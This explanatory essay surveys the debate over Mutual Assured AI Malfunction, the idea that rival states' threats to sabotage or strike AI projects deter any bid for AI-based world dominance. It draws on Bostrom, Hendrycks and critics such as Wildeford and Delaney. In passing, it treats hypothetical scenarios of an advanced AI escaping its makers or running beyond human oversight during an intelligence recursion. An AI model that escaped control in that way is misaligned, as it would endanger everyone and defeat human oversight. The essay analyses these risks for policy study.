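# Sabotage and deterrence between states as a check on AI dominance

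## What it means to turn an AI lead into dominance, and how rivals might stop it

Several writers on AI policy argue that if one country came close to an AI system that could overturn the military balance, its rivals would sabotage the project or bomb it. A government that expected this, they say, would not try to dominate the world with AI. The argument borrows heavily from nuclear deterrence. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China.

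### From a lead to dominance

An AI lead is the gap in capability between the most advanced state or project and its nearest rival. People usually measure it by how many months the rival would need to reach the leader's current level. Dominance is a much stronger position, in which one state can impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped most of the later debate, calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a sharper test: the dominant party must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make, so being able to destroy them is not enough. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that dominance may also require safety from their present and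 future attacks.

A dominant party might go on to build a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he warned that one with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever.

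The usual explanation of how a state could turn an AI lead into dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously, each generation designing the next. The hoped-for or feared result is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A recursion could greatly widen the gap in power between states even if the leader stayed the same number of months ahead. Suppose capability on some scale doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/d) times the rival's. With a doubling every twelve months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If a recursion cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody has such a scale for military power.

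Without a speed-up of that kind, an AI lead falls far short of dominance. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a ten-thousandfold gain, he said, would leave it with a modest share of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change, especially if it surprised the world, could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A state would start with far more than a billion dollars, though its rivals would too.

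*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for AI to give a country a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. The new AI must also undermine existing deterrents, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. A country whose software, drones and factories are years ahead still lacks a decisive advantage if a rival's missiles could survive an attack and hit its cities.

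### Would the frontrunner use its advantage?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project that did get that far would use its advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. He looked for an answer in the one modern case that comes close, the American nuclear monopoly. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States was the only nuclear power from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

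Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter by the magazine's editor Ben Walker, describes two ways people at the time thought the United States could use its nuclear monopoly. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and, if necessary, carried it out; Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who at some point favoured preventive war. Or it could have used the monopoly to found a world government that controlled the bomb. The United States tried a mild version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have taken control of atomic weapons and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed penalties for a breach. The plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the West could outvote him.

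It is debatable whether their four-year nuclear monopoly gave the Americans a decisive advantage. One member of Grace's reading group thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities, followed by more bombs as they were built, might have let the United States dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities might only have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the second member is right, the monopoly was only a lead. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* remarked that what counts as decisive also depends on one's values, since a state unwilling to kill millions of people cannot use an advantage that requires it.

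Bostrom gives three reasons for American restraint and asks whether they would apply to an artificial agent. People dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and governments rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. Human organisations also have to worry that internal factions may split off once the campaign begins. Finally, a first strike would have caused enormous losses, above all in lives. An AI with goals of its own might not share the human aversion to such gambles, and it would have no factions.

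The comparison is different for a state that keeps control of its AI. Its leaders would still be cautious and its ministries would still quarrel, but it could dominate its rivals with far less destruction. Walker imagines a government that could disarm every other country at the flick of a switch, without a death or a broken window. It is hard to be confident that such a government would show the restraint of 1946. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most obvious use of this power: forcibly shutting down all other AI programmes, which would make the first state's position permanent.

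*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that none of Bostrom's steps is certain. A superintelligent power might never gain a large enough advantage, and an AI would not necessarily want to control the world even if power served its goals. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts a singleton, but it does much less to reassure a rival government, which has reason to worry if it merely thinks the danger is serious and may have no second chance if it guesses wrong.

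### Deterrence, prevention and preemption

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by threatening harm in response. The deterring side sets a red line, a limit that the other side must not cross, and threatens to respond if it does. The other side must believe that the deterring side is both able and willing to carry out the threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, uses Taiwan as its example. The implicit red line is a large Chinese attack on the island, and the threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic damage.

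Deterrence can take two forms. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but threatens harm afterwards, as when governments promise sanctions against an aggressor who may well win on the battlefield. With AI, a state could use denial by showing that it can ruin a rival's training runs, or punishment by threatening to hit the rival's ports or power stations if it went ahead.

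A second distinction is between preemptive and preventive attacks. A preemptive attack forestalls an attack that the striker believes to be imminent, as when a state sees its neighbour fuelling missiles and fires first. A preventive attack forestalls a future shift in power, even though the other side may not be planning an attack. The war that von Neumann wanted against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s would have been preventive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the same position from the weaker side, saying that a Russia that hears America will have nuclear weapons next year must either surrender or try some desperate gambit to destroy the programme. An attack on an unfinished AI project would also be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on what the project's owner might be able to do later. Katzke and Futerman call such attacks preemptive,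 meaning that they would have to come before the AI exists, but by the usual definitions they are preventive.

### The idea before MAIM

The proposal to bomb data centres reached a wide public in 2023 through a *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the EA Forum reproduces in part as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He called for an international moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, including those run by governments and armies. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the signatories should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He considers it more important to prevent extinction by AI than to prevent a full nuclear exchange, and asks nuclear-armed allies to accept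 some risk of such an exchange.

Yudkowsky's threat has a different purpose from the one in later proposals. He insisted that nobody should frame the matter as a conflict between nations, and his rule would have bound its enforcers as much as anyone else. The later proposals start from rivalry and have each rival make the threat. Both approaches depend on an assumption stated in MIRI's analysis, that there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and at which an attack would prevent smarter-than-human systems.

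In 2024, momentum in American policy circles favoured a race to build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world depends on the race. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed such a race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX" rating, a priority ranking in defence procurement, for items the project needed. All twelve members voted for the report. It defines AGI as systems that would surpass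 the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

Congress had other priorities, and the commission's own focus shifted slightly. Its next annual report gave prominence to quantum technology alongside AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which rejects the race strategy, notes that some key decision-makers take it seriously. In the paper's account, the national project would probably first automate AI development, then use the result to automate work on other technologies, until some of these yielded the decisive advantage.

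In December 2024, Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, published an internal critique of the case for racing to superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed actors who put their own survival first. The case for racing needs both assumptions, and they ask what follows from them.

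If the first superintelligence will cancel everyone else's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence, and so as a reason for war. Full-scale war with the United States would be as bad for them as losing the race. But they might judge that an attack on data centres and chip factories, by cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones, would stay limited, since Washington would not want a nuclear exchange either. They could prefer that risk to certain subjection. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid such an attack: its adversaries fail to grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed; the project stays secret, which they think its scale makes close to impossible; or its adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. That belief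 becomes harder to hold as the leader pulls ahead, so a wider lead gives rivals less reason to keep racing and more reason to attack.

A state that escapes attack faces two further dangers, which defeat the purpose of those who advocate a race. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race pushes them to build it before adequate controls exist. If they kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have so much power at home that liberal democracy probably could not survive.

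Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the race is a trust dilemma, although racers tend to assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. Let R be a state's payoff if both sides hold back, T its payoff if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so racing is better whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, P still exceeds S, but R exceeds T because even a solitary race brings the dangers above. Each side then prefers mutual restraint, but will hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will too is greater than (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)). If the loss from being left behind (P − S) is nine times the loss from racing alone (R − T), that threshold is 90 per cent. Governments seldom trust each other that much, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification.

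Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. MIRI's analysis suggests otherwise, because a new general-purpose model can advance automated AI research even if nobody intended it to. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on borrowed assumptions that may be wrong. If superintelligence would arrive slowly, or would not disable submarines and missiles, rivals have less reason to attack, though there is also less reason to race.

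### The argument in five premises

Katzke and Futerman treat the likely attack as a reason for both sides to sign a treaty. Writers on deterrence treat the same attack as a safeguard in itself, provided the leader sees it coming. Their claim concerns any bid for dominance, that is, any attempt to turn an AI lead into dominance, above all by starting an intelligence recursion. Spelled out, it has five premises:

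1. Rivals would see the bid in time to act.
2. They would be able to stop it.
3. They would choose to stop it, in spite of the risk of retaliation.
4. The leading state expects all this and finds the attempt too costly.
5. The standoff that results lasts.

Rivals stop a bid for dominance if they detect it, have the means to stop it and use them, whatever the leader believed beforehand. But they deter it only if the leader believes in advance that they would stop it, and even a false belief can deter. For example, a rival's best weapon might be a flaw, unknown to the leader, in the software that cools the leader's data centres. The rival could use the flaw to wreck a training run, but it deters nobody while it stays secret, and revealing it would let the leader repair it. Conversely, a government with a mediocre cyber force and a reputation for recklessness might deter a bid that it had no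 means of stopping.

Successful deterrence also does less harm than sabotage, because no data centres are destroyed and peace holds. If the leader misjudges its rivals and goes ahead, they may still destroy the project, so that nobody achieves dominance, but one nuclear power will have attacked another.

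## The proposal: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought these premises together in March 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It calls any act meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and presents deterrence by the threat of such attacks as one part of a wider strategy. The other parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI systems and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes military use of AI and a secure supply of chips.

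Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, explained the timing in a podcast released the same month by the national security site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). The American Manhattan Project proposed in 2024 depended on a substantial lead, and by early 2025 he thought China was too close behind for Washington to count on one. He also expected AI to become much more prominent in politics quite soon, and wanted governments to have a better plan ready by then.

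### Why rivals would act

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rival governments have a motive to stop a state from building superintelligence, whether they expect that state to keep control of the AI or lose it. If the state keeps control, it can threaten the survival of every rival. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the state that built it.

The argument does not depend on the rival knowing how likely each outcome is. Suppose it thinks the makers will keep control with probability *p*. Its expected loss is then *p* × D + (1 − *p*) × C, where D is the harm of being dominated and C is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. If both harms are catastrophic, the expected loss is catastrophic for every value of *p*. A worried government can therefore want the project stopped even while experts disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

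The fear of a controlled superintelligence is mostly about what it would invent. Hendrycks told the podcast that AI might help find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken a country's second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) put less weight on any particular weapon than on the general ability to develop and field new ones faster than anybody else. They doubt that promises would help, and write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would be used only for peaceful purposes.

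Loss of control frightens a wider group of countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think humans are most likely to lose control during an intelligence recursion, when they would oversee the AI systems very little. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as the three most cited AI researchers, all believe developers might lose control of such a process. An ally of the leading state has little reason to fear conquest by it, but would suffer as much as anyone from an uncontrolled AI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even allies to object to a recursion.

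The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the leader's superintelligence gives it no decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, emphasize this possibility in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the most detailed early criticism of MAIM. They point out that AI advanced at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind. If that continues, nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate. China might also steal the leading models, and nuclear powers might protect their arsenals well enough to keep a credible deterrent.

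A defender of the paper replied in the comments under the article that this was no disagreement. The defender argued that a state is endangered by the gap in capability between it and its rival, and that there would be less reason to attack if everybody could be confident that the gap would stay small. A recursion would undermine that confidence, since it could widen the gap very quickly. Hendrycks gave an illustration in the podcast: OpenAI might have about 200 researchers, and an AI that did research as well as they do could run in 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which would amount to ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. The calculation leaves out the chips that the copies would need to run and to do experiments, so the real speed-up would be much smaller. But a rival government that takes even a small fraction of it seriously has reason to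 treat a recursion as the beginning of a bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the actions a state can take to stop a rival's AI project as an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work so that the finished AI is disappointing. If this fails, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply. Physical strikes on data centres are a further step, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

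The paper's appendix denies that the paper advocates attacks, and in the podcast Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless". Others think states could escalate further. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and several uses of nuclear weapons to the possible steps. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

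Each action on the ladder can both delay the project and show the leader that its rival is serious and prepared to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja rely a good deal on this signaling. They imagine a state applying gradually harsher measures to express its discomfort, and tying its worst threats to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, to give the leader a reason to choose safer ones. They argue that even if diplomacy has failed completely, the first acts of sabotage would show that the leader had crossed a line.

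Covert sabotage is a poor way to communicate red lines, because the victim may not notice it or may blame an ordinary fault. A saboteur that wants to send a message has to give up some secrecy, and so some protection from reprisal. It seems workable to do this privately, by admitting the sabotage and explaining the reasons through diplomatic channels.

Theft also has a place on the ladder, although it damages nothing. The defender of the paper who answered Wildeford and Delaney suggested that stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a rival that can copy the leader's best models has less need to destroy anything, which helps explain why a state that is behind might tolerate a race for a long time.

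### In what sense MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM is the default because large AI projects are easy to spy on and fairly easy to disrupt, and the powers with most to fear from a rival's success can do both. A state seeking a monopoly therefore has to assume that its competitors will disable its project before it is finished. They add that the standoff requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states recognise the position they are in.

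Hendrycks and Khoja make the physical case for this claim. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is very lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would spend time and money that its competitors were putting into better models. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that secrecy would be no easier, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. How much an attack would hurt such a project is disputed.

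These are reasons to think that rivals could stop a bid, but they do not show that any government already felt deterred in 2025. Hendrycks was more careful about this in the podcast than the word "default" suggests. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not claim that China was talking in these terms, and did not think it was paying attention to the idea yet. He expected decision-makers to come round to it as AI became more important and as more of them accepted what his co-author Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the view that very powerful AI may arrive within the decade.

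Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this sort of doubt by arguing that spies and military hackers don't need a theory of superintelligence, because their job is to collect information about a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. This is plausible, so the means of sabotage probably exist, but a head of government might still not order their use.

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarised the paper, raised a related puzzle in the comments and credited it to the writer Robert Wright. If AI is advancing as quickly as many forecasts suggest, a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun sabotaging American projects. The reader wondered whether adversaries were holding back because they expected espionage to keep them from falling far behind. They may instead not believe the forecasts, or they may be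 carrying out sabotage that nobody has noticed. The apparent lack of sabotage shows only that vulnerability alone had not led to open attacks.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The paper argues that states will have to work to maintain the default, as the superpowers did with mutual vulnerability in the nuclear arms race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles, since a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reach similar understandings not to harden their AI projects against attack. Even a rumour that a rival was building a fortified data centre could cause alarm, because it would suggest that the rival intended to go ahead whatever anyone else did.

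The paper also recommends that states explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance. If each side knows roughly what the other would do at each stage, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. The paper urges states to improve their espionage and their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that no leader feels obliged to use missiles. It also calls for keeping AI chips from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

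Building data centres far from cities borrows from the nuclear doctrine of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its missiles at military bases rather than population centres. An attacker could disable a remote data centre without killing many people. Hendrycks pointed out that the power supply matters too, since disabling a power plant that also served a city would cause far more trouble than disabling one built for the data centre alone.

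States that want to attack only dangerous projects must be able to recognise them. Most data centres run ordinary services for consumers and businesses. The paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they need not rely on spying to tell these from data centres running a recursion. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed one another to fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Because an inspector inside an AI company could learn valuable secrets, the paper suggests that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether the site was complying. Joint off-switches would go further by letting more than one state shut down a project. They would give a worried rival an alternative to sabotage, but someone would have to design a switch that the leader could not secretly bypass.

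Hendrycks told the podcast that American AI companies should not try to make themselves proof against spying by other major powers, an odd result for a national security strategy. He thought doing so would take many years, force companies to dismiss or vet much of their workforce, and make the standoff less stable by leaving rivals uninformed. Yet the paper's section on nonproliferation, as the Center for AI Safety summarised it, calls for developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence. The two demands are compatible if security is good enough to stop a terrorist group but too weak to stop a major intelligence service. Companies would probably find it hard to aim for that level reliably, and a state that stole the weights might fail to protect its own copy.

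A state making the threats would also have to limit its own AI development, and MIRI includes such limits in its description of MAIM. A government that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead would appear to be seeking dominance itself, and Delaney expects that China would probably provoke American escalation by doing this. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown.

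Hendrycks and his co-authors regard the standoff as temporary. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it should hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. Deterrence gives the parties a reason to build inspection systems, which then make firmer agreements possible. In the podcast, Hendrycks left open the possibility of proceeding to superintelligence much later, under more agreeable conditions, with clear sharing of benefits or some multilateral arrangement. Meanwhile, he expects rivalry to continue in robotics, drones and chips. Whether the measures would keep the peace for that long depends on how states behave in a crisis.

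### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM makes both a descriptive and a normative claim. The descriptive claim is that rivals will sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, or that the fear of sabotage will prevent one. The normative claim is that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability because the alternatives are worse. It is possible to accept either claim without the other. A strategist might expect China to attack American data centres and conclude that the United States should defend them better. Someone else might favour mutual vulnerability but doubt that either government would dare to carry out the sabotage.

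Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred its descriptive and normative parts, and a defender conceded in reply that it could have been clearer. The defender took the descriptive part to be a set of fortunate facts: AI projects need vast concentrations of chips, states can watch and cripple those projects, and they have a motive to do so when a rival might pull far ahead or lose control. The normative part concerns what happens when those facts change. Training might come to need fewer or more scattered chips, and governments might heavily secure their projects. States that valued the standoff would then have to preserve it deliberately, for instance by keeping their chips concentrated and unfortified. A state could impose some of these conditions alone, by threatening to attack an underground data centre while the rival was still digging, but others, such as declaring how much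 computing power one has and what it is used for, require agreement.

By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were separating the tensions that any race to superintelligence would create from MAIM's proposals for managing them. In their account, the default is "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states might attack early and on poor intelligence, and MAIM is a framework for making this more orderly. The original paper used "MAIM" for the situation that states were already in, while their reply uses it mostly for a remedy to that situation. When he shared the reply, Khoja remarked that it perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original had.

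The change lets MAIM's proponents answer critics who blame it for the risk of war, because they can say the risk comes from the race itself. But it weakens the claim that stability comes by default. If frightened governments would by default attack too early, then stability depends on the escalation ladders, inspections and dialogues, few of which exist.

Delaney has tried to estimate the probability that the descriptive claim is true. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China objects, and sets out three conditions that must all hold. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost wholly (about 70 per cent). The second is that China, given that expectation, takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent). The third is that the United States, given both, backs down rather than risk a world war (about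 60 per cent). Multiplying these gives roughly 25 per cent.

These are one analyst's judgements. Delaney's second step counts actual attacks, so the product measures the chance that sabotage happens and works. It does not separately count the outcome the strategy is mainly meant to produce, in which the United States foresees the sabotage and never races. He mentions this possibility, and counting it would raise the total. Still, a 25 per cent chance that the dynamic slows AI by six months or more is a modest forecast for something the paper describes as the existing strategic situation.

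Whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is desirable depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Delaney considers a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, one that slows both the United States and China, and a race that the United States wins unopposed. Slowing down would allow more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its makers intend. The drawbacks are a chance of war and a future that the United States must share with China.

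Some invented figures show how these trade off. Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent in a race and 70 per cent after a long slowdown, a shared future would be as good as an American one, and nuclear war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The standoff is then better than the race if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29 per cent. Someone who thinks the extra time would raise the odds only to 55 per cent should accept a risk of no more than about 9 per cent. Much of the disagreement about whether MAIM is a good idea comes from different guesses about alignment rather than about deterrence.

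People who prefer American dominance would reject the assumption that a shared future is just as good. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object to the threats themselves, which they call "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. That reply is fair when a state really is seeking dominance, but a mistaken attack on a project that would never have led to dominance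 would still be aggression, even if the attacker's fear was sincere.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make MAD work. For AI, they mark four as missing and three as uncertain.

| What makes MAD work | Does it hold for AI? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
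|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of nuclear weapons | No | Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war |
| Clear visibility of an incoming attack | No | Developers might hide or scatter their projects, and outsiders may misjudge the threat even from open ones |
| Clear attribution of the attack | No | An AI could imitate another country's methods, or attack with no evident operator |
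| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a country's defences |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Uncertain | Sabotage is untried, and a developer can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere |
| States are very unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons are inert, but an advanced AI might escape its makers |
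| Both sides understand all of this | No | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the list measures MAIM against the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it therefore does not matter whether a state could hit back after a first strike. They say attribution does not matter either, because a leader who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if the leader would never learn who was responsible. They call this preemption, although the original paper's phrase, "preventive sabotage", fits the usual definitions better. They add that the parallel with MAD was only ever "pedagogical". Hendrycks had told the podcast in March that he used the acronym mainly to allude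 to MAD.

MAIM does not require a rival's hackers and missiles to survive a first strike, because the rival uses them first rather than in retaliation. Attribution also matters for a different reason than it does in a nuclear exchange, where the victim has to know who fired in order to fire back. Under MAIM, the victim of sabotage is the leading state, which cannot punish a saboteur it cannot identify. Poor attribution therefore makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, and so more likely, although it also makes it harder to use sabotage as a warning.

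Loss of control also plays a different role in MAIM than in nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers can keep arsenals for decades because warheads do not launch themselves. MAIM does not require any state to keep a superintelligence, and the chance that one might escape gives rivals a further reason to stop it early, which reinforces the threat of sabotage.

The remaining conditions still matter if MAIM is seen as prevention, and one becomes harder to meet. MAD is deterrence by punishment, and it can tolerate many failures because even a few dozen warheads out of hundreds would cause unbearable losses. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which works only if sabotage stops the project. A partly successful attack might delay the leader by only six months, which a determined government could accept. Wildeford and Delaney marked this condition uncertain, and the reply about prevention gives no reason to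 be more confident.

A preventive threat also needs a red line, but one that comes earlier, while the project is still harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is a usable line. They add that an ambiguous line can also deter, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to draw a nuclear response. Their claim that deterrence does not require a precise line is more convincing than their claim that a recursion would be easy to recognise.

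Mutual understanding is just as necessary under prevention, since a secret threat does not deter. That understanding may develop over time. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and norms could change again once officials take superintelligence seriously.

The reply therefore removes only attribution from the four conditions that Wildeford and Delaney considered missing. The defender who answered them in the comments agreed that limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. The defender said that neither seemed a problem while AI companies had terrible security and few large data centres, but that states would eventually have to deal with both.

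The deterrence may also not always be mutual. Nuclear rivals can destroy each other's cities, but a country without an important AI project has nothing comparable to lose, so nobody can restrain it by threatening to sabotage its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Sabotage might hold the United States and China in balance while leaving Russia, which has a nuclear arsenal and little to gain from the race, as the most dangerous participant.

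The leader can also threaten to punish whoever sabotages it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the Iranian case as their model, but there a superpower acted against a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons. In the case MAIM was designed for, the attacker would probably be the weaker side, and its target would have one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Whether a rival would take that risk is one of the main disputes about the proposal.

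If the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid, the long record of nuclear peace is no longer evidence that MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja make a reasonable case that MAIM can meet a lower standard, since it has to last only some years while MAD has lasted for generations, and that MAD survived despite strains on its assumptions about rational leaders and secure retaliation. But a preventive strategy still has to be judged on its own requirements, starting with whether rivals can detect a bid for dominance in advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes observability as a critical vulnerability. A government that cannot properly observe its rival's projects may miss the one that leads to dominance, or sabotage one that was harmless.

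## Would rivals see the attempt in time?

To act in time, a rival has to notice the leader's project and recognise it as a bid for dominance with some weeks to spare. In an AI Frontiers essay on observability, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold illustrates how a government could misjudge this. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was about to pull ahead and trigger sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and learn of it only after China had superintelligence.

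### Seeing a data centre and knowing what runs in it

Satellites can spot a large data centre, and records of chip sales give a further clue to a rival's computing power. Computing power is a fair guide to capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation used on a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

Satellite photographs and sales records don't show what a data centre's chips are doing. A data centre needs chips, cooling and a large power supply whether it answers consumers' questions or runs AI systems that design their successors, and its owner can often switch between the two uses by running different software. Inspections could settle the matter. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose obtaining them by threatening sabotage, but David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, finds this circular. The threat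 works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell without inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI, but Abecassis points out that governments have reason to resist such blackmail.

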